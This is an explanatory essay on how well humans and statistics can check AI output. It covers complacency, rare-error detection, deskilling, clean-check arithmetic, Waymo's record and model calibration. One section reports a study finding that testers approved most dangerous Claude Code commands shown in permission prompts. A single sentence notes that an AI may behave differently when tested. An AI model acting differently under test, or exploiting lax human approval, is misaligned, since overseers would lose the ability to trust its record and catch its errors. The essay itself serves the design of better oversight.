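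*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail an earlier version with 24 people. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block, and the program caught either 14 or nine of them. The group with changing reliability was soon finding over 80% of the malfunctions left to them, while the group with constant reliability continued to find a low proportion. Whether the constant program caught 14 or nine made no significant difference, although the subgroups were too small to rule out an effect. The researchers had told all participants that the program was imperfect and that they had to supervise it.

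When the 1993 participants had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently, no matter how reliable the program was. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey built on this result in a 2010 review that attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. When tasks compete, people give less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling and more to the ones they must do themselves. They may look straight at a gauge without registering what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey found this tendency in both experts and beginners, and concluded that people can't overcome it with simple practice.

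On this account, complacency has little to do with laziness. A paralegal with client calls to return is putting attention where it usually does the most good. The office should therefore expect someone who fits checks in between other work to catch a smaller share of errors than someone who spends twenty minutes only checking, and it can set aside time for checking.

### Why rare errors are harder to find

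A paralegal can reread a contract for as long as necessary, unlike Mackworth's volunteers, who could not look again once the pointer had jumped. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this distinction for radiologists, who can also look for as long as they like. They search for something very rare, since screening in North America finds only three or four cancers in every 1,000 women.

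People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time. This is called the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which lower prevalence alone raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or higher. Professional radiologists and airport security officers also show the effect.

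According to Caruso and colleagues, people can tell a target from a harmless object about as well when targets are rare, but they want more evidence before they report one. Under a leading theory, they also give up the search sooner. Part of the explanation may simply be that their attention lapses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and found that lapses of attention accounted for most of the rare targets participants missed.

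Stopping a check sooner can be sensible when errors are rarer. If the AI's error rate drops from 10% to 2%, someone who follows Lijo's stopping rule shortens the check and catches just under 60% of errors, down from just over 90%. They accept missing a larger share because there are fewer errors to find. Someone whose mind has wandered hasn't made that choice, and may overlook a wrong renewal date on a million-dollar lease as easily as a misspelt street name.

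Feedback also matters. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and blood cells in which people became biased against reporting rare targets only when they learned after each trial whether they had been right. Repeated confirmation that nothing was there seems to teach people to expect nothing. Paralegals rarely get such confirmation, so the effect on them may be milder. But all these experiments involved searching pictures or video, and comparing a summary with a contract is a different task, so the percentages can't be applied to it directly.

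### One dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve a command before running it. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated classifier the default reviewer for most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents evidence for the change, including an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

A research vendor recruited the testers, who knew they were being evaluated in a coding study but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen was changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

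The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after they had seen 50 or more prompts. The classifier did equally well throughout.

The fall from 17% to 5%, which looks like a vigilance decrement, explains few of the misses. About five testers in six approved the dangerous command even early in the session, before they had had much time to tire. The testers also caught little that the classifier missed. They refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, so blocking every command that either one rejected would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them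 safe, but stresses that the classifier misses 11%.

Anthropic also found that in ordinary work, its users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude puts forward for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for prompts as a sign that many people click through by reflex. These rates don't measure how often people catch errors, though. Most commands are harmless, so even an attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and people may reject a sound plan because they would rather do the job another way. Still, the difference fits the idea that people engage with decisions that come up occasionally and affect the whole task. At some point, 62% of users have also bypassed permission prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

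The 13.6% detection rate may not apply to developers in general. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a decision it wanted to make. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a destructive command would not have harmed them, and some may have assumed that the test environment was disposable. A developer with a live database would probably check more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the testers who got through 50 prompts were like the rest. If they were the ones who clicked fastest, some of the drop in detection between early and late prompts reflects who they were. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

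The office's paralegals should do much better than the testers, because the office pays for $10 worth of reading, while approving a command takes a second. But closer engagement doesn't guarantee that people catch errors. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026) gave people recruited online the questions on which the model GPT-5-mini had been least confident. On their own, people got 28.4% right. When they could see the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, they got 38.3% right, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

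Nearly all of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant. This is good for someone who just wants more right answers, but poor for an office that pays people to catch mistakes, because a checker is only useful when the AI is wrong. However, the participants were mostly answering hard questions outside their own field, whereas a paralegal knows contracts and can consult the source.

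### When the checkers lose the skill

Complacent checkers could find the errors if they paid attention. Bainbridge worried about a more lasting problem, that people lose skills they no longer use. The first operators of an automated plant understood its faults because they had run it by hand, but their successors would only have watched it run. Similarly, a paralegal who has written several hundred contract summaries knows where a renewal date is often easy to miss, but a new recruit who has only checked the AI's summaries may not.

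The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to detect polyps. The centres used the system on some days and not others, which allowed a comparison of doctors' unaided work in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working unaided, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

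Adjusting for the patients' age and sex didn't remove the decline, but there are other explanations. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list, and the number of procedures in the study almost doubled. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those centres had had a lucky first quarter. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed.

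Even with the system switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before they had it. Most trials show that such systems help, so something else may have lowered the figure, perhaps a different mix of patients. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that exposure to AI had weakened the doctors' unaided performance, and that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors who had been weakened in this way.

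*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an October 2025 editorial in *Endoscopy*, discusses a longer study that had a different result. Okumura and colleagues followed one centre for three years and over 4,700 matched cases, and found no decline in detection rates when doctors did colonoscopies without AI. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, and the others stayed about the same. However, the team included people who had developed the system, and a single centre may be unusual. The two studies leave it uncertain whether experienced doctors lose any skill, and neither looked at beginners, who still have the most to learn.

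Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. The office could similarly have each paralegal write a few summaries a month without the AI. At $35 a summary, this is a cheap precaution, and it would show whether anyone was getting worse.

### When checking stops paying because the checks are bad

Suppose complacency, rare errors and fading skill together lower the office's detection rate from 0.8 to 0.2. The break-even error rate then rises from 2.5% to 10%. If the AI gets 5% of summaries wrong, full review now costs $30,000 a month instead of $15,000, because the paralegals miss 40 errors instead of ten. Having no review still costs $25,000, so the office would save $5,000 a month by cancelling it.

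The AI still produces 50 faulty summaries a month, and only the checkers have changed, so the office has no new reason to trust it by default. Checkers who caught nothing would not be worth using at any error rate, but that would not justify trusting an AI that got every summary wrong. Part of the case for replacing permission prompts relies on the same faulty reasoning. The testers' 13.6% is a good reason to stop relying on the prompts, but whether the agent should act without a person's approval depends on how often its commands are dangerous and on what else would stop the dangerous ones.

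The calculation does support spending more on a better check. If a check caught 80% of errors again, it would be worth up to $20 at this error rate, so the office could double what it pays per check before reviewing became no better than skipping review.

Poor checking also makes the office underestimate its AI's error rate. Out of 50 faulty summaries, the paralegals used to find 40 and now find ten. A manager who still assumes a detection rate of 0.8 will infer from those ten that there were only 12 or 13 faulty summaries, an error rate of about 1.25%. That is below the old break-even rate, so the manager will stop the checks, believing that the AI has improved.

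### What improves a check

Several attempts to make people search more thoroughly for rare targets have failed in the laboratory, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes. Showing searchers which parts of the display they hadn't looked at didn't help, and neither did splitting the display in half. A forced delay before answering didn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect. Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still did worse when targets were rare. Studies disagree about whether having two people search the same image helps.

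Changing the question worked better, but not in every case. The low-prevalence effect disappeared when researchers asked people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present. It returned when a second group also had to decide whether the item they had picked was really a target. An office could ask its paralegals which line of a summary is most likely to be wrong and have them check that line against the contract. This might keep the effect from returning, because the contract would show whether the line is wrong, but nobody seems to have tested it.

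Another approach is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021, along with other designs that make people think before accepting advice, such as having to wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with only explaining the AI's recommendation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Deciding first also takes extra time. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

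To decide first, the paralegal could write down the contract's notice period, renewal date and liability cap before opening the summary. If this raised the cost of a check from $10 to $15 and restored the detection rate to 0.8, full review at a 5% error rate would cost $20,000 a month, $5,000 less than no review. The paralegal would probably still miss errors in terms that weren't on the list.

Highlighting doubtful passages takes less effort. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a field experiment at the consulting firm Accenture, in which a tool marked possible errors and omissions in AI-written text for business researchers. Their work became more accurate and didn't take significantly longer. The result is encouraging because the participants were professionals doing something close to their normal job. But readers may assume that unmarked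 passages are correct and miss the errors in them, so the method depends on how many of the real errors the tool marks.

The last remedy is to plant known errors among the real cases. Airports already do this by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags and telling the screener afterwards. Becker and colleagues tested the idea with simple displays in which people looked for a letter among similar ones. In one experiment, the targets were T and O, each of which appeared in a tenth of the 150 real trials. Adding 50 trials with a planted letter and feedback raised the share of real targets people found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

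Eye tracking showed that with the planted letters, people looked at about as many items as before, but they looked first at those resembling the letter the researchers planted most often. In another experiment, all the planted targets were of one type, and people got no better at finding the other type. Planting wrong notice periods may therefore help a paralegal find other wrong notice periods but not a missing liability cap.

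Other results are mixed. According to its title, the breast-screening study found that planted cases, which it calls catch trials, did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read every scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase.

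Planting errors is an expensive way to keep paralegals alert. At the laboratory's ratio of one planted case to three real ones, the office would need 333 extra checks a month, costing $3,330. If detection improved by the same 7.6 percentage points, the extra checks would pay for themselves only at an error rate above about 9%. Bainbridge also warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The office can reduce that risk by telling paralegals that some errors are planted and pointing each one out afterwards. It must also remove every planted error before the summaries go to anyone else.

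Planting a few errors is still worthwhile because the office has no other good way to measure its detection rate. Airports in some countries track each screener's results on the fictitious weapons, and in the United States a screener whose monthly score falls too low has to retrain. If the office plants 40 errors over a few months, at a cost of $400, and the paralegals find 12, its detection rate is nearer 0.3 than 0.8. This measurement is of little use unless the planted errors resemble the AI's real ones. The best source is a file of mistakes that earlier checks missed and clients later reported.

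## What a run of clean checks shows

Suppose the paralegal checks a random batch of the AI's summaries and finds no errors. The size of the batch mostly determines whether this shows that the AI's error rate is below 2.5%, the office's break-even rate.

### How many clean checks are enough

Assume for now that the paralegal never misses an error. If the AI gets a share p of its summaries wrong, a summary picked at random is right with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. At an error rate of 2.5%, 20 clean checks in a row would happen 60% of the time, so they are hardly evidence against that rate. A run of 119 would happen just under 5% of the time, and less often still at any higher rate. By convention, statisticians say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p once

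(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

Solving for n gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Cost at $10 a check |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 119 | $1,190 |
| 1% | 299 | $2,990 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $29,950 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $299,560 |

Real paralegals miss some errors. If they catch 80% of errors, they will find one in only 2% of their checks on an AI with a 2.5% error rate, and the office needs 149 clean checks instead of 119. If they catch 20%, the office needs 598.

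A run of 149 clean checks is enough to show that more checks of the same quality would cost the office more than they save, whatever the detection rate. At the break-even error rate, c/(dL), a check finds an error with probability c/L, or 2%, which doesn't depend on d. Those 149 checks cost $1,490, about three times the $500 loss from one missed error. The ratio is the same for other losses, because the office needs about 3L/c checks and each costs c. The office would have to spend about $3 million and read 25 years of summaries to show by clean checks alone that a million-dollar error is too rare to be worth looking for.

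Requiring a perfect run also fails most good systems. An AI with a 1% error rate would produce 149 clean checks only 30% of the time. The office can allow for some errors by checking more summaries. Finding no more than five errors in about 525 checks is equally good evidence that checking isn't worthwhile. An AI with a 1% error rate would pass that test three times in four.

The office has to set the number of checks in advance. If it keeps checking until it has seen 149 clean summaries in a row, even an AI exactly at the break-even rate will produce such a run after about 965 checks on average, which is less than a month of full review.

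### How much depends on prior belief

The 95% is the chance that a bad AI would fail the test, not the chance that this AI is good, which also depends on what the office had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose the error rate is either 1% or 5%, and the paralegal catches four errors in five. A run of 149 clean checks is then about 132 times as likely with the better AI as with the worse one. An office that initially thought the two equally likely should be 99% sure that it has the better one. If the office knows that only one such product in 100 is that good, it should be 57% sure.

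An office with no idea what to expect might treat every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n correct outputs out of n, the probability that the next is correct is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, apply this formula to a developer's past products. If ten out of ten met a standard, the next has an 11/12 chance of meeting it, so a vendor with ten good models still has a one-in-twelve chance that the next is bad. This estimate is optimistic because the formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

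Littlewood and Strigini also derive a version for software that runs continuously. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a,

where a and b describe the observer's prior belief. An observer with no prior belief sets a = 1 and b = 0, and should give even odds that the program will last as long again as it already has. Because b is added to t₀, prior belief counts like hours of testing already done. With a = 1, someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only 1,000 must begin with a belief worth 999,000 hours. The test then contributes almost nothing to the conclusion.

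### Failures too rare to find by testing

Aircraft software has to meet standards of this kind. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli consider a requirement that a system fail on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion. That means an average of ten billion hours between failures. A test lasting until the first failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even then, one failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

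Fixing each fault as it appears improves a program, but it doesn't make proving the program reliable much quicker. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so those that remain are the hardest to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one experimental program and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take 340,000 years.

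Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that a tester can run much faster than anyone uses them. If a program receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it, sixteen days of testing could be enough. But they point out that someone must also decide whether each answer is right. An AI that summarises contracts could work through years of old contracts quickly, but the office would take much longer to check the summaries. Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 would take 30 months' worth of summaries and nearly $300,000 of paralegal time.

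The office therefore can't rely on a clean record to rule out its rarest and most expensive errors. It can check every contract large enough for a million-dollar mistake, or keep the AI away from those contracts, without having to measure a tiny error rate.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

Driverless cars have the best-documented record of any AI system that works without a person checking each decision. In 2016, before that record existed, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* how many miles it would take to show that such cars are safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-error formula, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.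 Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show the same for injuries.

Those are minimums for cars that never fail. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, developers would have to drive them 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it for deaths, and 161 million miles for injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

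Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,000 or more expected of human drivers over the same distance. Chance is not a plausible explanation for such a large difference across so many crashes.

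The human figure allows for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that allowance, the reduction would still be about 74%. Quartz (2026) reports that critics want more independent evaluation, because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

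The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo would be slightly short of the 275 million miles, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison and doesn't publish deaths separately.

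It does report 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, roughly three instead of 58. A car that avoids nearly all serious crashes probably avoids most deadly ones too, but that assumes the two have similar causes. A rare fault that killed people without causing many lesser injuries would hardly affect the total. Waymo has also simulated its system in reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. This is useful evidence, although it covers only the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers have already caused.

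Waymo's record is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion, because Waymo collected it while carrying passengers. The company uses other methods, including simulation and a formal safety argument, to decide whether to release new software, and uses the crash data to confirm those decisions afterwards. The published comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too little on them.

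### When the record misleads

All these calculations assume that the checked cases are a random sample, that errors are independent, that the checker's verdicts are right, and that the system stays the same. All four assumptions could be false for the office's record.

How responses are sampled can change a measured accuracy more than the choice of AI does. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) audited an automatic scorer that decides whether a chatbot has made up facts about a non-existent film, city or scientist. One audit deliberately included many difficult responses, and another drew equally from each model and type of prompt. Crayton measured precision, the share of flagged responses that a reference rater also judged to be made up. For responses to a neutral follow-up question, precision was 67% in the difficult audit and 96% in the balanced one. For two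 other types of prompt, it was 63% in the difficult audit and 97% in the balanced one, and 68% and 79%.

Both audits used the same scorer. Some of these figures rest on fewer than 30 flagged responses, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain. Still, an office could easily make the same mistake. The AI will look better than it is if the paralegal picks short, familiar contracts to check, and worse if they pick only difficult ones.

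An office that checks only flagged summaries has a more serious problem, because it can't tell how many errors are in the rest. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove a similar result in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* for filters that select documents for review, such as those used in lawsuits. Labels from the selected documents, however many there are, cannot set an upper limit on how much the filter has missed. To set one, someone has to sample the rejected documents. To rule out nine or more errors among the office's 900 unflagged summaries with 95% confidence, the paralegal would have to read about 250 of them, chosen at random, and find no errors. Even a random sample can mislead if the AI behaves differently when it is being tested.

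Errors that come in groups make a sample less informative than its size suggests. Suppose 150 clean checks cover 15 contract templates, with ten summaries from each, and the AI reads a given template either always correctly or always wrongly. The paralegal has then in effect tested only 15 cases. These checks can rule out only error rates above 18%, but the office had a limit of 2.5% in mind.

Grouped errors also weaken the case for having a second AI check the first. If each AI gets 1% of summaries wrong and their errors are independent, both fail on one contract in 10,000. But if all the errors fall on the hardest tenth of contracts, where each AI independently fails 10% of the time, both fail on one contract in 1,000, ten times as often. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in programs written by separate teams. In experiments, combining such programs improved reliability, but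 by much less than independence would imply.

A detection rate of 80% is also an average over different kinds of error. If the paralegals catch every wrong date but don't know that a certain clause caps the client's liability, they will pass every summary that omits it. Clean checks then can't put an upper bound on how often the AI makes that mistake, no matter how many there are. Crayton's audits have a similar weakness, because the reference rater was another language model.

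An update to the AI can make the whole record out of date. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, so the only way to gain confidence from testing is to run the repaired version for a long time. Waymo combines miles driven with many software versions, partly because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. The combined data is reasonable for estimating the service's overall effect on safety, but it can't show that the newest version is as good as the average. Similarly, the office can't assume that 149 clean checks of last month's model apply to this month's.

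### Long tasks and repeated runs

A long task can be unreliable even if the error rate is low. Suppose a client buying a company needs summaries of 100 of its contracts. If each summary has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent doing a 100-step job, if any wrong step ruins the result. To succeed 95% of the time, the agent would need an error rate of no more than about 1 in 1,950 steps.

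Showing that the agent is this reliable would take 5,841 clean steps, or 59 complete tasks without a failure. Checking whole tasks is usually better, because steps are rarely independent. An agent that runs tests on its own code may notice a mistake and fix it, in which case the formula is too pessimistic. An early misunderstanding can also spoil everything that follows. If all the office's errors fell in one client's batch out of every ten, the other nine would be perfect, even though the average error rate was still 1%.

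An average score also doesn't show whether an AI would succeed again at a task it has done correctly once. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of a set of tasks. One always fails the same tenth of them, while the other has a 10% chance of failing any task on any attempt. If each agent attempts every task ten times, the first gets 90% of the tasks right all ten times and the second only about 35%. A test that runs each task once would give both agents about the same score. The first agent is safer to use unchecked, provided someone can identify the tasks it fails.

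The second agent's mistakes are easier to catch. If the office's AI errs at random, the office can have it summarise every contract twice and compare the dates, notice periods and liability caps. The two summaries would disagree on about 20 of the month's 1,000 contracts. Checking those 20 would cost $200 and, at the usual detection rate, catch about eight of the ten errors. The monthly cost would fall from $5,000 with no review to about $1,200, plus the price of the second run. But if the AI misreads the same clause the same way each time, the two summaries will agree and the office won't catch the error by comparing them.

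## Calibration: whether stated confidence matches accuracy

Besides running the AI twice, the office could look for doubtful summaries by having the AI state a confidence with each one, such as 95%. It could then apply the break-even rule to each contract separately, checking every summary with a confidence below 97.5% and accepting the rest. This works only if the AI is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

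The usual illustration, which goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid, is a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. In symbols, let C be the confidence attached to an answer, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The AI is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every value of c.

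### Ten bins of answers

Suppose the office gives the AI 1,000 hard questions about old leases, and a paralegal looks up the right answers. The office sorts the AI's answers into ten bins by stated confidence. For simplicity, each bin holds 100 answers with the same confidence.

| Stated confidence | Share right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5 |
| 15% | 15% | 0 |
| 25% | 20% | 5 |
| 35% | 30% | 5 |
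| 45% | 40% | 5 |
| 55% | 45% | 10 |
| 65% | 55% | 10 |
| 75% | 60% | 15 |
| 85% | 70% | 15 |
| 95% | 85% | 10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it. Here it is 8 percentage points, or 0.08. This AI is overconfident overall, since its average confidence is 50% but only 43% of its answers are right. The ECE doesn't show this because it ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy.

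The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer with 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the total if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. A perfect score is 0, and this AI scores 0.199. An AI gets its best average score by stating the true chance that each answer is right.

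An ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins, and ten equal bins are too coarse for the office. Suppose the AI gives half of the month's summaries a confidence of 99% and the other half 95%, but the first half are right 95% of the time and the second half 99%. All the summaries fall into the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 97%, so the ECE is zero. If the office checked every summary with a confidence below 97.5%, it would check the more accurate half and pay $18,000 a month. Checking the less accurate half would cost $10,000, and checking nothing would cost $15,000.

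### Telling right answers from wrong ones

An AI that states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help a user decide which answers to check. On the lease questions, the AI could have reduced its ECE to zero by stating 43% confidence every time. Its Brier score would have worsened to 0.245, because that score also depends on how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones.

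Researchers measure this separation with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AI in the table scores 0.77, and one that always states 43% scores 0.5. Ahuja's 52% on summaries of real filings is also an AUROC, and is close to chance.

Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor ranking. The office could use the table to read every 95% as 85%, every 85% as 70%, and so on. On the same 1,000 answers, this would remove the whole calibration error and lower the Brier score from 0.199 to 0.190, but the AUROC would stay at 0.77 because the order of the answers wouldn't change. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, relabelling a score can't recover information the score never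 contained.

### Groups hidden in the average

Dey and colleagues give an example of an AI that states 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time. Its wrong answers all confuse minutes with hours. Its calibration error is zero, yet anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every mistake.

The office's AI could have the same flaw. Suppose it states 99% confidence in each of 1,000 summaries and gets ten wrong, nine of them among the 100 lease summaries. It is calibrated on average, but 9% of its lease summaries are wrong. If the office knew this, it could check only those summaries and cut its monthly cost from $5,000 to $2,400.

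A model's calibration can vary with the difficulty of the questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles, but nearly all of them were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Pooling the sets would therefore hide part of both errors.

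To vary only the difficulty, the researchers also asked the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to state the chance that the guess was correct to within a certain number of years. Official life tables gave the true chance. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated a 34.2% chance on average, but the true figure was 9.6%. People show the same pattern, and one explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal that changes less than accuracy as a task gets harder.

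A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires an AI to be calibrated within each of many groups, including overlapping ones. The office would have trouble confirming that an AI meets it. Showing that the error rate is below break-even took 149 clean checks, so doing the same for each of 15 contract templates would take 2,235 checks and cost $22,350. It makes more sense to start with the groups that someone already has reason to worry about.

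### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can take the highest of the probabilities for A, B, C and D as the model's confidence. For a short written answer, the researcher can show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of "true". Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic developed the second method in 2022 and found that large models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

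Token probabilities are harder to use on a contract summary. A model may split its probability between "90 days" and "three months", so neither looks likely even though both are right. Many vendors don't give customers the probabilities. Later training can also make them less well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

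Asking for a percentage works with any model and takes almost no extra effort, but the model generates that percentage as text, like the rest of its answer, and it may reflect the wording of the request as much as the chance of error. Models also favour certain figures. In the life-expectancy test, GPT-4o gave a rounded figure every time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 18% of the time. An AI that reports 95% or 100% but nothing in between is of little help to an office with a threshold of 97.5%.

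A third method compares several summaries rather than two, and uses the share that agree as the confidence. This tends to expose invented details, which vary from one attempt to the next, but not misreadings that the system repeats each time. Researchers can also train a second program, called a probe, to predict errors from the model's internal activity. They need many answers already marked right or wrong to train it. They also need access to the model's internals, which an office that buys its AI from a vendor usually lacks.

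### How well the models of 2026 are calibrated

The results vary widely by model and task. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state their confidence in each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would average 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidences were near 25% or above 80%.

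Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation, and GPT-5 did better when it was set to reason for longer than the minimum. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question. Underconfidence is safer for the office than overconfidence because it leads to unnecessary $10 checks instead of $500 errors. However, the comparison between models and people is weak because it relies on one volunteer, and newer models have replaced most of the models tested.

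Calibration was far worse on a much harder test. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and then try to resolve them. On the 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open, its average forecast was 61.7%. It resolved nine, or 10.3%, with proofs or counterexamples formalised in the proof checker Lean. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time.

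The AUROC was still 0.714. Of the 17 conjectures rated 75% or higher, the model resolved four, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use the forecasts to decide what to try first, but not to estimate how many conjectures the model would resolve, since they implied 54 and it resolved nine. The overconfidence probably looks worse than it is because the list included only conjectures rated above 50%, which favors those the model happened to overrate. The model also made these forecasts before any work began, whereas the office needs to know how confident it is in a finished summary.

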